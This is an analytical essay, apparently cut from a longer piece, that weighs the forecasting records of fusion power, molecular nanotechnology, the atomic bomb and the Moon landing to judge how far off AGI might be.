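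Laser fusion has progressed much faster lately. NIF's gain rose from 0.03 in 2017 to 0.69 in August 2021, passed breakeven in December 2022 with a gain of 1.5, and reached 4.13 in April 2025, an average increase of about 90 per cent a year from 2017. Besides a higher gain, a laser power plant would need a much faster firing rate and much cheaper fuel. NIF fires about two shots a day, while Holdren estimates that a plant would need ten a second, about 400,000 times as many. The fuel pellets cost about $10,000 each when he last checked, and a plant could afford only a few cents for each.

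### Why the tokamak record stopped rising

A tokamak holds heat better if it is larger or has a stronger magnetic field. In the 1970s a laboratory could build a record-breaking machine in a few years, learn from it and build another. TFTR and JET were already large national or international projects. With the superconducting magnets available in the 1990s, the next big improvement required an even larger machine.

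That machine is ITER, which 35 countries are building in southern France. Its plasma will fill 840 cubic metres, six times the volume in the largest tokamak now running, according to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte* (2026). The empty steel vessel will weigh about 5,200 tonnes. European manufacturers needed 16 years, more than two million hours of work and 750 kilometres of welds to make five of its nine sectors. Wurzel and Hsu give ITER a projected confinement time of 3.7 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds in TFTR's record shot.

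Progress slowed after 1995 because each further step became so large and expensive that one machine took up most of a researcher's career, not because the physics had run into a known limit. Researchers kept working on smaller tokamaks, and on JET until it closed in 2023, but mainly to understand plasmas better and to prepare for ITER.

A stronger magnetic field offers a way around the size problem. Other things being equal, doubling the field raises the fusion power per cubic metre sixteenfold. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building the SPARC tokamak with high-temperature superconductors, which carry large currents in fields that would disable older superconducting magnets. SPARC should come close to ITER's triple product despite being much smaller. If it does, it will set the first new tokamak record for triple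 product in more than thirty years.

### Promised dates

At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with a different date for each level of funding. A demonstration plant would run in 1990 if researchers got as much money as they could usefully spend. Smaller budgets would delay it to 1993, 1998 or 2005, and on the lowest budget the planners expected no plant. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but Congress never provided the money.

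Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. They collected 45 texts from the 1980s to 2022 that said how long fusion would take, and fitted curves to the estimates. By their curve, the expected wait for the first plant to supply a grid was 19.3 years three decades before the study, 28.3 years two decades before, 27.8 years one decade before, and 17.8 years at the time of writing. They concluded that the joke was technically wrong and that progress was accelerating.

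According to the curves Takeda and colleagues fitted, forecasters in 1993 expected fusion power in about 2012, 19 years away. By 2023 the wait was only a year and a half shorter, and the expected date had moved to about 2041. If the expected date had stayed the same, the wait would have fallen by ten years per decade. When Takeda and colleagues fitted straight lines instead, the wait fell by 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and 4.3 years for a commercial plant, and neither trend was statistically significant.

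Takeda and colleagues also counted jokes as forecasts. Their analysis treats a 2003 remark, "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy", as a prediction of 50 years. Several of the most recent entries are the targets of companies looking for investors.

Three definite predictions about fusion were wrong or are about to be. A 1989 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put fusion 10 or 20 years away, a 2005 history of the American programme gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and a 2016 article in the *Journal of Fusion Energy* put commercial fusion electricity probably 10 years away. But in 1989 a committee led by Holdren said that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later, which still looks sensible. Most of the missed dates came from optimists, and a forecaster who had listened to the cautious experts would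 have little to correct.

### Was fusion short of money?

Fusion researchers often reply that nobody funded the programme that was meant to meet the dates. The 1976 plan supports them: American spending on magnetic fusion fell in real terms during the 1980s, and by the 1990s it was below the plan's lowest option, which would not have led to a plant. The plan's forecasts assumed that Congress would fund the programme, so the missed dates don't show that they were wrong.

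Nobody has tested the claim that more money would have brought fusion power sooner. The projects that did get their money are better evidence, and their record is mixed. The American government funded and built TFTR, whose designers hoped for scientific breakeven, but its best gain was 0.28. ITER's partners have given it many billions of dollars, and it is still far behind schedule. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. More recently, a three-year campaign to repair the edges of the vessel's sectors contributed to the delay, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. More money might have prevented some of this by paying for prototypes or for two competing machines, but bad welding surfaces are an engineering problem.

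Funding also depends partly on results. Governments lost interest in fusion when oil became cheap in the 1980s, and disappointing experiments did not help revive it. Forecasting when fusion will arrive requires forecasting its budgets too, so a field's failure to keep its funding is a legitimate part of the base rate.

The shortage of money probably explains a good part of fusion's delay, perhaps a couple of decades, but not all of it. Investors have put far more money into AI, so the part of the delay caused by underfunding gives little reason to expect AGI to be late, at least while the investment lasts. The part caused by machines performing worse than planned, or taking longer to build, is a better reason for caution.

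### Holdren's case against a commercial reactor before 2050

Holdren has worked on fusion on and off since the 1960s and hopes it will succeed, but he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. He thinks the problems beyond breakeven are not much easier than reaching breakeven.

One obstacle is damage from neutrons, which quickly weaken most structural materials and make steel and many other metals intensely radioactive. Operators might have to replace reactor parts so often that the plant would never pay for itself, and the radioactivity would complicate every repair. Researchers learned little from JET's short pulses about how components would withstand years of neutron bombardment.

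The fuel is another problem. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so a plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Tritium is radioactive and, like other forms of hydrogen, escapes easily. Holdren expects it to be very hard to keep leaks within present limits for nuclear plants. Other fuels would avoid much of the trouble with tritium and neutrons, but they are so much harder to burn that he doubts any early reactor will use them.

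Even a reactor that worked might be too expensive. Fusion fuel would be cheap, but so is uranium, and most of the cost of electricity from today's nuclear plants comes from building and maintaining them. Every economic study Holdren took part in found that it would be very hard for fusion to undercut nuclear fission.

Holdren admits that he has not followed the field closely since he left the White House in January 2017. CFS's magnets and NIF's breakeven both came later. They weaken any argument that net scientific gain is out of reach, but they do nothing to solve the problems of neutrons, tritium or cost, which make up most of his case.

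### SPARC, ITER and Helion in late 2026

CFS expects to supply electricity to the grid in the early 2030s. It plans to start with SPARC, which will show scientific gain but generate no electricity, and follow it with a power plant in Virginia called ARC. CFS's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Builds on Learnings from SPARC* (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC. In them, the company and its academic partners calculate that ARC would produce 400 megawatts of net electricity from about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power. They also identify where they still need data from SPARC.

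The company's case for SPARC itself is strong. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) explains that CFS designed it for a gain above 10, so it could fall well short and still exceed 1. The operators can also try different combinations of magnetic field and plasma behaviour. According to CFS's chief science officer, outside experts who reviewed the early design doubted only that the company could build the magnets. CFS has since tested 13 of the production magnets that surround the plasma, and they performed almost identically. Shankland works for CFS, but the argument relies on decades of published tokamak results.

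The schedule is less certain. CFS originally aimed to start SPARC in 2025. In January 2026 its marketing chief, Joe Paluska, said the machine was about 70 per cent complete, and in July its chief executive said it was about 80 per cent complete but had no news on the completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. At that pace, assembly would finish around September 2027, though such percentages are only a rough guide. In October CFS was still aiming for a start in 2027, according to UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million in the US for fusion energy chips*. The first plasmas will be gentle, and CFS will attempt breakeven later.

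In *The ‘Power Move’* (2026), a promotional article in the Los Angeles Times, Paluska also said that fusion is "actually two years away". He was talking about switching on SPARC, whereas the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away is about commercial power.

ITER's assembly is going well. The last major component of the reactor's core arrived in October 2026, and six of the core's nine sections are now in place. 24tv.ua reports that the project expects to install the last section in mid-2027, about half a year earlier than planned. Under the 2024 schedule, research starts in 2034, the magnets reach full energy in 2036, and deuterium-tritium operation begins in 2039, four years later than in the 2016 schedule. The goal is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, according to *World's largest engineering project begins to recreate the Sun's energy on Earth* (2025). ITER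 will not supply power to a grid, so a power plant based on its results would come even later.

Helion, a company in Washington state, has made the boldest promises. Its machines compress plasma in short pulses and recover electricity from the changing magnetic field, without a steam turbine. In 2021 it expected its Polaris prototype to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. In 2023, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*, it agreed to supply Microsoft from a plant due online by 2028 that would produce at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up.

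Both promises have since become weaker. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had removed from its website the prediction that the plant, Orion, would produce electricity by 2028. Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year, without defining them. An executive has ruled out full power in 2028, so it will come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. That change is small, because a start late in 2028 with a year's ramp-up would always have meant full power in 2029. The change to Polaris matters more, because its goal is now to demonstrate electricity from fusion, which requires only that the machine convert some fusion energy into electricity, however much it consumes.

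Physicists have also questioned whether the design can work. Neuhauser describes two papers. In one, Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. In the other, Karl Lackner doubts that the fuel nuclei in a power plant could stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion assumes. Helion replies that it can recover energy far more efficiently than past machines, and before the nuclei cool. Polaris has reached 150 million degrees, and the company wants 250 to 300 million for commercial operation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*. In the same article, Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, said that the company was on track for 2028 but that he worried about it.

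CFS's dates are much more credible than Helion's, and they do not strictly contradict Holdren's bet. ARC could supply the grid in the 2030s and still fail commercially if its components wore out too quickly or its electricity cost too much.

### The argument that AGI must be further off than fusion

According to an argument from an internet forum, AGI must be at least as far away as fusion, and probably further. The argument describes the two technologies without naming them. For technology A, which is fusion, scientists fully understand the physical laws, they agree that an existing blueprint will work, and a worldwide consortium has tens of billions of dollars to build it. For technology B, which is AGI, nobody agrees on the underlying rules, the general view is that existing designs will fail at any scale, and the largest projects cost tens of millions of dollars, which many people consider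 too much. Most readers who don't know which technology is which would, on this argument, expect A first.

A physicist can calculate the triple product that a fusion reactor needs and compare it with what SPARC or ITER should reach, but AI researchers have no such formula for general intelligence. However, known physical laws are mainly evidence that a technology is possible, and much weaker evidence of when it will arrive. Lawson published his criteria in 1955, and plants that meet them and sell electricity are still years away. Conversely, Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before anyone understood thermodynamics. One reader gave the example of the railway that Hitler planned for Europe, with rails three metres apart. It needed no new science, yet nobody built it, while much more surprising technologies have since become ordinary.

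Another reader objected that fusion, like AGI, has no agreed blueprint for the task that matters. Physicists largely agree that a large enough tokamak can release more fusion energy than its heating systems put in, but not that it can supply electricity at a useful price. Supplying electricity at a useful price is the achievement that corresponds to AGI, at least if AGI must do its work at a cost comparable to a person's.

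One reader thought that fusion experts consistently expect success too early, while AI experts expect it too late. The author answered that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century. Both are partly right. Early promises about AI were far too optimistic, but some recent advances have come sooner than forecasters expected.

Another reply was that fusion is hard only when it has to be controlled, as the hydrogen bomb shows. AGI might resemble the bomb because it would keep going once achieved, with no delicate balance to maintain. The same reader also gave a counterargument, that fusion starts by itself in every star while intelligence has appeared on only one known planet. Neither point helps much in forecasting AGI. The bomb analogy assumes that building AGI is the easy part, which is what the two sides disagree about.

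The premise about funding is now badly out of date. Power Magazine reports that CFS has raised $4 billion, about 30 per cent of all the capital that has gone into the fusion industry, which implies a total of around $13 billion. The largest technology companies spend many times that on data centres every year, mostly for AI. AI has also become a source of money for fusion, because data centres need so much electricity. In March 2026, OpenAI was discussing a deal with Helion for up to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035, according to Power Magazine's *OpenAI in Talks with Helion to Secure Fusion Energy*. Helion, which has not yet finished a plant the size of Orion, would need a hundred of them to supply 5 gigawatts.

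The premise about scaling no longer holds either, because there is now no consensus that larger versions of existing designs must fail. Legg and Kokotajlo expect current approaches to produce AGI or something close to it within a few years, while Marcus still thinks something important is missing. The remaining premise, that nobody has a theory of how much AGI requires, is still true.

The history of the triple product supports a better argument for caution. By 1995 it had grown exponentially for 26 years and fusion researchers understood the physics well, but an extrapolation would still have been wrong by decades because the next step needed a machine that took decades to build. Short forecasts for AGI, such as the AI Futures Project's, also extend recent trends. However, AI companies can train a new model in months, so they learn from each attempt much faster than fusion researchers do.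 AI would stall in a similar way only if the next step became too slow or too expensive to take. A shortage of electricity could cause this, and The Spokesman-Review lists it among the biggest constraints on Microsoft's plans for AI.

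## Molecular nanotechnology

Nobody has built even a rough prototype of the factory that molecular nanotechnology requires, so most of the argument has been about whether such a factory is possible. Fusion researchers, by contrast, have built many reactors and measured how far each fell short.

The American engineer Eric Drexler outlined molecular nanotechnology in a scientific paper in 1981 and made it famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", microscopic devices that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond. Assemblers could copy themselves and together build almost anything from cheap raw materials. According to Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler thought they would bring people something close to immortality and let them settle the solar system, but could also threaten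 life on Earth.

### How the factory would work

Drexler worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis. The book describes a desktop factory. Machinery inside it would sort molecules from the raw material, pass them into a vacuum and attach each one to a handle. Conveyors would carry the handles to tiny positioning devices, and each device would press its molecule against a chosen spot on a growing part until a bond formed. Drexler called this step mechanosynthesis. Larger devices would then join the parts into bigger ones, and eventually into everyday objects.

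In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and collide at random, so a chemist has to find molecules that react only in the right place. Drexler's machines would control where each reaction happens, so they could add an atom at one site without changing an identical site next to it.

The factory would be fast because small parts travel shorter distances. A part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often, so each gram of machinery can process a million times as much material. Drexler calculated that a kilogram of machinery could make a kilogram of products every three hours, and he expected the products to cost a dollar a kilogram or less. The price would be low only if the factory could build more factories. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares this to the potato, which contains intricate molecular machinery but costs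 less than a dollar a pound because potatoes make more potatoes.

Living cells are also Drexler's best evidence that molecular machines can work. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids one by one into proteins, in the order that the cell's genes specify. But ribosomes work in water and make only proteins, so they don't prove that stiff machines in a vacuum could make a laptop.

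### What exploratory engineering can establish

Drexler had no way to build his factory, so he relied on exploratory engineering, which means designing a device that needs tools nobody has yet and using established physics to calculate whether it would work. If the design leaves wide margins for heat, wear and error, a good result shows that at least one version of the device breaks no known physical law. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson thought little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong.

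The method has worked before. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Reaching orbit takes about 9 kilometres per second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket's starting mass must be about 7 times (e²) its final mass. This is difficult but possible. Gunpowder's exhaust speed is roughly 1 kilometre per second, which raises the ratio to about 8,000 (e⁹). Tsiolkovsky could therefore conclude, 41 years before any rocket reached space, that liquid fuel would take people there and gunpowder would not.

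Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives this example along with Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, which was about 19 years early. It concedes that these are selected successes and that counting the failures might make the record look much worse.

Like Lawson's criteria for fusion, even a correct calculation of this kind does not show when the technology will be built. It may also not show how to build it, just as an architect can prove that a stone arch will stand without knowing how to hold up the stones until the last one is in place. Drexler's task was also harder than Tsiolkovsky's, because Tsiolkovsky's conclusion depended mainly on exhaust speed, while a nanofactory needs a great many different reactions to work reliably. Chemists had tried hardly any of these reactions in the way Drexler proposed.

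### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. *Engines of Creation* had first interested him in nanotechnology. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that assemblers were physically impossible. Drexler answered with an open letter in 2003, and they published a final exchange that December.

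Smalley thought an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. His machines would move whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together, and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley conceded that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do the job, so Drexler clearly won this part of the argument.

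Smalley then asked how an assembler could use enzymes, which in his view work only in water and so can never make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without them, and his machines would add control over position. Smalley also overstated how much biology depends on water. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) cites the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which does not operate in an ordinary watery environment. But none of this showed that a machine in a vacuum could match an enzyme's precision.

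Smalley's best objection was that two molecules can react in many ways, and pushing them together does not control which reaction occurs. He compared this to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. An enzyme succeeds because it surrounds the molecules with a large, precisely shaped group of atoms that guides them. Drexler said that a designer who got the wrong product could change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley suspected that very few reactions would work.

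Neither man had the data to settle this. In 2000, Hla and colleagues had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move single atoms, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. The list therefore had at least one entry, but nobody knew whether it was long enough for a factory.

Smalley ended by treating Drexler's lack of a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work. But a goal may still be possible without a known strategy, though people should expect a long wait. Drexler had already quoted one of Smalley's sayings against him: scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, and those who call it impossible are probably wrong. The first half of that saying has held up well for nanotechnology, which has taken longer than its proponents expected.

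### Richard Jones's criticism

The British physicist Richard Jones accepted that Drexler's design broke no physical law, but in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) he judged it the least likely way to build sophisticated molecular machines.

Jones drew the opposite lesson from cells. Drexler had reasoned that if evolution could make such good machines from soft, unpromising materials, engineers with diamond should do much better. Jones replied that soft materials suit conditions at this scale, where molecules constantly bombard every part and surfaces stick together. Cells use the random collisions to bring their components together and the stickiness to hold them in place, whereas a rigid gear has to resist both. On this view, cells are evidence for wet, flexible machines and perhaps even against dry, stiff ones.

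In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005), Jones turned his doubts into research questions. One concerned heat, which makes every part jitter by roughly √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the part's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the width of an atom. An arm a hundred times floppier jitters by 0.2 nanometres, enough to miss its target. Drexler had calculated that his positioning arm would be stiff enough. Jones agreed, but wanted simulations of whole machines that included jitter in the mountings.

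Jones also pointed out that small diamond clusters often grow a graphite-like skin, so Drexler's gears might not keep their shape. The friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low wherever he could compare them with detailed simulations. The book only outlined its motor, and its vacuum needed valves that would let in the right molecules while keeping out practically all water and oxygen. Finally, Drexler hoped to start with wet machines made of protein-like material and use them to build dry ones, but Jones could not see how anyone would get from one to the other when the two systems were so incompatible.

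In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, a 2008 reply to another of Jones's articles, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who both worked on Drexler's approach, called such problems "research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones might not have disagreed, since he wrote that he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but would offer $2 million for preliminary studies. In a later post, *The slow road to digital matter*, he wrote that researchers had made little progress on his six challenges since 2005.

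### The 2006 assessment

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, molecules join up without anything to position them. The council's committee found self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices but not for complicated ones, because errors accumulate. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about 37 per cent of products with a million parts will be perfect. With ten million parts, fewer than one in 20,000 will be. A complex factory therefore needs some way to prevent or correct errors.

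The committee also considered factories like Drexler's, which would position molecules deliberately. It found that his calculations used accepted science but that hardly any experiments had tested the main ideas. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such factories, and recommended funding experiments that would link the theory to real results. These findings supported neither Smalley's claim that the technology was impossible nor any forecast of when it would arrive.

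### How the word succeeded without the goal

The committee was reviewing the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which the American government set up in 2000 to coordinate research across its agencies. The agencies spent about $1.1 billion under it in 2005. By 2016 Congress had provided about $21.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*.

Very little of this money went towards Drexler's factory. The initiative covered research on anything between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size, which includes a lot of chemistry, electronics and materials science. In 2004 Jones listed stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and tennis rackets reinforced with carbon nanotubes among the products then sold as nanotechnology. Garfinkel (1990) had already noticed that people used the word for different things, and that chip makers used it for ever smaller circuits. Drexler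 eventually switched to "molecular manufacturing" to avoid the confusion. A writer in The New Atlantis, an American journal, argued that politicians believed they were investing in Drexler's vision.

Drexler said money was lacking because people mistakenly believed his goal was infeasible. Jones, who sat on funding panels, replied that few scientists had applied for grants because few thought the idea had any chance of working. Ben Snodin, a researcher with a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology, guessed in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022) that reasonably well-directed work received $10 million to $100 million a year. Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of what the American initiative spent in 2005.

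Molecular nanotechnology is therefore a weak example of a failed moonshot, because few people have had the money to pursue it. The scientists' reluctance is still some evidence against it, since they knew the chemistry, but much weaker evidence than a well-funded attempt that failed would be.

### Predictions and probabilities

In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, published in December 2003, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease by the 2020s. Three years of the decade remain, and nobody has built the kind of assembler he meant. Other enthusiasts claimed in 2005 that the technology would take 15 years. Jones said at the time that this was not credible, and he was right. In 2022 Drexler thought researchers were still building the tools they would need to build better tools,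 according to Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing*.

Snodin's estimates are much more cautious, and he calls them very rough. He separates several versions of the technology because the evidence differs so much between them.

| Version | What it would do | Snodin's chance that it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Molecular machines join small molecules into useful products | Certain, because ribosomes do it |
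| Complex | Stiff machines in a vacuum do this quickly and feed larger assembly machines | About 50% |
| Consequential | The complex version makes a wide range of excellent products for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and its own weight in products every three days | 5–25% |
| Advanced nanotechnology | Any nanoscale design, including softer ones, does about as well as the consequential version | 20–70% |

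If advanced nanotechnology is possible, Snodin's median date for it is 2110. He guessed that researchers had come about 10 per cent of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take more than 300 years, so progress would have to speed up a great deal to meet his median date. In 2013, Hanson guessed that something similar would take 100 to 300 years.

Snodin gave advanced nanotechnology a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. About 3 percentage points of this came from the possibility that transformative AI would arrive first and develop it. He got that figure by multiplying a 16 per cent chance of such AI by 2040, a 50 per cent chance that the nanotechnology is possible and a 40 per cent chance that AI would deliver it in time. He put the chance of the nanotechnology arriving without help from transformative AI at 1 to 2 per cent.

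### Molecular engineering in 2025 and 2026

In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's logo by moving xenon atoms one at a time. Snodin thought this technique had not improved very much by 2022. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have since developed an AI system that manipulates single molecules to build custom materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026).

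That is still very far from a factory. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A microscope tip that placed one atom a second would need more than a quadrillion years to make it. A factory would need about five trillion devices, each placing a million atoms a second, to make it in three hours.

In May 2026 an enthusiast, John Clark, wrote in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades* that work reported in a new paper had answered the sticky-fingers objection by giving researchers control over how atoms bond as well as where they sit. Such control would remove one obstacle but leave the problem of scale. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) describes a workshop that year at which researchers were still proposing basic designs, including a "molecular printer". Drexler co-founded the institute to prepare society for such technologies.

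Progress has been faster with biological materials. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a designed shape. Scientists have moved from fixed shapes to moving devices for sensing, drug delivery and electronics, as Dam describes in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (2026). The structures are still fragile and hard to make in bulk, and they can provoke an immune reaction. Protein design has gone further. In 2022, South Korea approved a Covid vaccine based on a designed protein. David Baker received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. The other winners were Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins.

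These methods could be the beginning of Drexler's wet route, but most researchers use them for medicine and biology and do not plan to go on to build a diamond factory. *Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook entry updated in July 2026, gives the view of a reader who believed in Drexler's vision around 1990 and now thinks that powerful molecular technology will come but will look more like biology than clockwork. The entry still credits Drexler with making it happen sooner.

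### The comparison with AGI

The human brain is stronger evidence that AGI is possible than the living cell is for Drexler's factory, because AGI only has to match people, whereas the factory has to do far more than any cell. The factory's closest counterpart in AI would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, which no existing brain shows to be possible.

The brain does not prove that a computer can do the same work. Jones argues that molecular machines may depend on water and soft materials, and someone could similarly argue that intelligence depends on living tissue. But AI systems already do many kinds of intellectual work on silicon chips, whereas nobody has made a working machine of Drexler's dry, rigid kind.

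Many of the same people have made large claims about both nanotechnology and AI. Drexler was affiliated with MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and *Engines of Creation* warned about "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" together. Kurzweil and Hanson have written about both. Snodin, who now goes by Benedict Bruckamp, has moved from nanotechnology to testing AI models. Kurzweil's record on nanotechnology is a good reason to distrust his dates for AI. It matters less for forecasts based on measurements of AI systems, because those measurements don't depend on anyone's enthusiasm.

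In 2022 Snodin thought Drexler's design was arguably a more plausible blueprint for advanced nanotechnology than machine learning was for AGI. AI has since advanced much faster, which suggests a detailed blueprint matters less than being able to build, test and improve something. Nanotechnology researchers have no complete system to test and no measure of progress equivalent to fusion's triple product, so Snodin could only guess how far they had come.

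Customers already pay for AI that falls short of AGI, but Snodin expected the first steps towards a nanofactory to have few commercial uses, which would give investors little reason to fund them.

But sales can also lead a field away from its original goal. Companies made money from nanotechnology by selling sun cream and trousers, which didn't bring a nanofactory much closer. The success of today's AI products is evidence for near-term AGI only if improving those products also leads towards AGI.

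## The atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the human genome

Fusion and molecular nanotechnology have both missed their target dates, but three other famous moonshots succeeded close to or ahead of schedule. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, about two weeks after its target date, and landed people on the Moon in 1969, five months before its deadline. An international project finished sequencing the human genome in 2003, two years early. A forecaster who looked only at fusion and nanotechnology would wrongly conclude that moonshots never succeed.

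### The atomic bomb

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Albert Einstein also doubted it, comparing the attempt to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, and Niels Bohr thought the chances of success were remote.

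They had a good argument. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, but protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so even among fast protons, only about one in a million hit a nucleus. Rutherford's colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium with protons of around half a million electronvolts, and each split released about 17 million. At one hit in a million, the protons would have carried about 30,000 times as much energy as the splits released.

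Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that Rutherford was talking only about proton beams, and was right about them. Newspapers soon dropped that qualification. Two days after the speech, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) told readers in New Zealand that experiments had proved the hope of atomic power was moonshine.

The solution was the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. It has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. Within weeks of the speech, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a reaction would spread by itself if a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, but he did not know of an element that would do this. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons split uranium, and other physicists soon showed that each split releases two or three more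 neutrons. If two of these neutrons each split another nucleus, the number of splits doubles at every step, and 80 doublings use up about a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second.

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release atomic energy but played down the prospect because he feared a terrible weapon. A reader of the blog Backreaction doubted this, arguing that most scientists are too ambitious to suppress a discovery. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's famous dismissal of atomic energy was not a sincere forecast.

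When the American government committed itself to building an atomic bomb, physicists knew which reaction they wanted but not how to produce enough of the right uranium or plutonium. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, thought in December 1941 that the basic physics, planning and pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars. A year later, in a report to President Roosevelt, he asked for full-scale plants, itemised $500 million in costs and said that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, but probably no earlier. Atomic Archive puts the eventual cost at more than $2 billion, which Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* estimates at $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money.

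The test on 16 July 1945 was very nearly on time, though Bush's planners had hoped for enough material for six bombs by then and the army had used only three by mid-August. The project kept to its schedule by building several kinds of plant at once, before anyone knew which would work, an expense few peacetime projects can afford.

Nuclear fission had immediate and enormous consequences for war, but its effect on energy, Rutherford's subject, was much smaller than people expected. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power is not especially cheap today, and it supplies about 9 per cent of the world's electricity.

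### The Moon landing

When President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon in May 1961, the United States had put one man in space, for 15 minutes. Engineers had understood for decades how much fuel a Moon rocket would need. But they had never joined two spacecraft in orbit, and some scientists worried that a lander would sink into deep dust.

*The perils of spaceflight prediction*, in The Space Review, describes a 1963 British television recording in which Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer who had proposed communications satellites in 1945, discussed the American Moon programme. Clarke expected people to fly around the Moon "possibly in five years, certainly in ten", and they did so five years later. But he thought it very unlikely that the programme, which was costing $10 million a day, would land anyone and bring them back before 1970. In 1951 he had suggested 1978 for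 a Moon mission and thought he was being wildly optimistic. Even a prominent enthusiast for space travel was too pessimistic about the landing, though only slightly by 1963.

Clarke was far too optimistic about what would follow. In the same broadcast he predicted a landing on Mars in 1988 and thought there might be a base there before the end of the century. He also thought that space travel would bring a new Renaissance. Future and Cosmos' *The Lesson From Arthur C. Clarke's Predictive Errors* (2014) objects that the 1970s should then have been a decade of great art. Others were too optimistic as well. The presenter of the broadcast, the astronomer Patrick Moore, expected a Moon base by the end of the century, and in 1981 the physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote that there would be many space colonies by about 2010.

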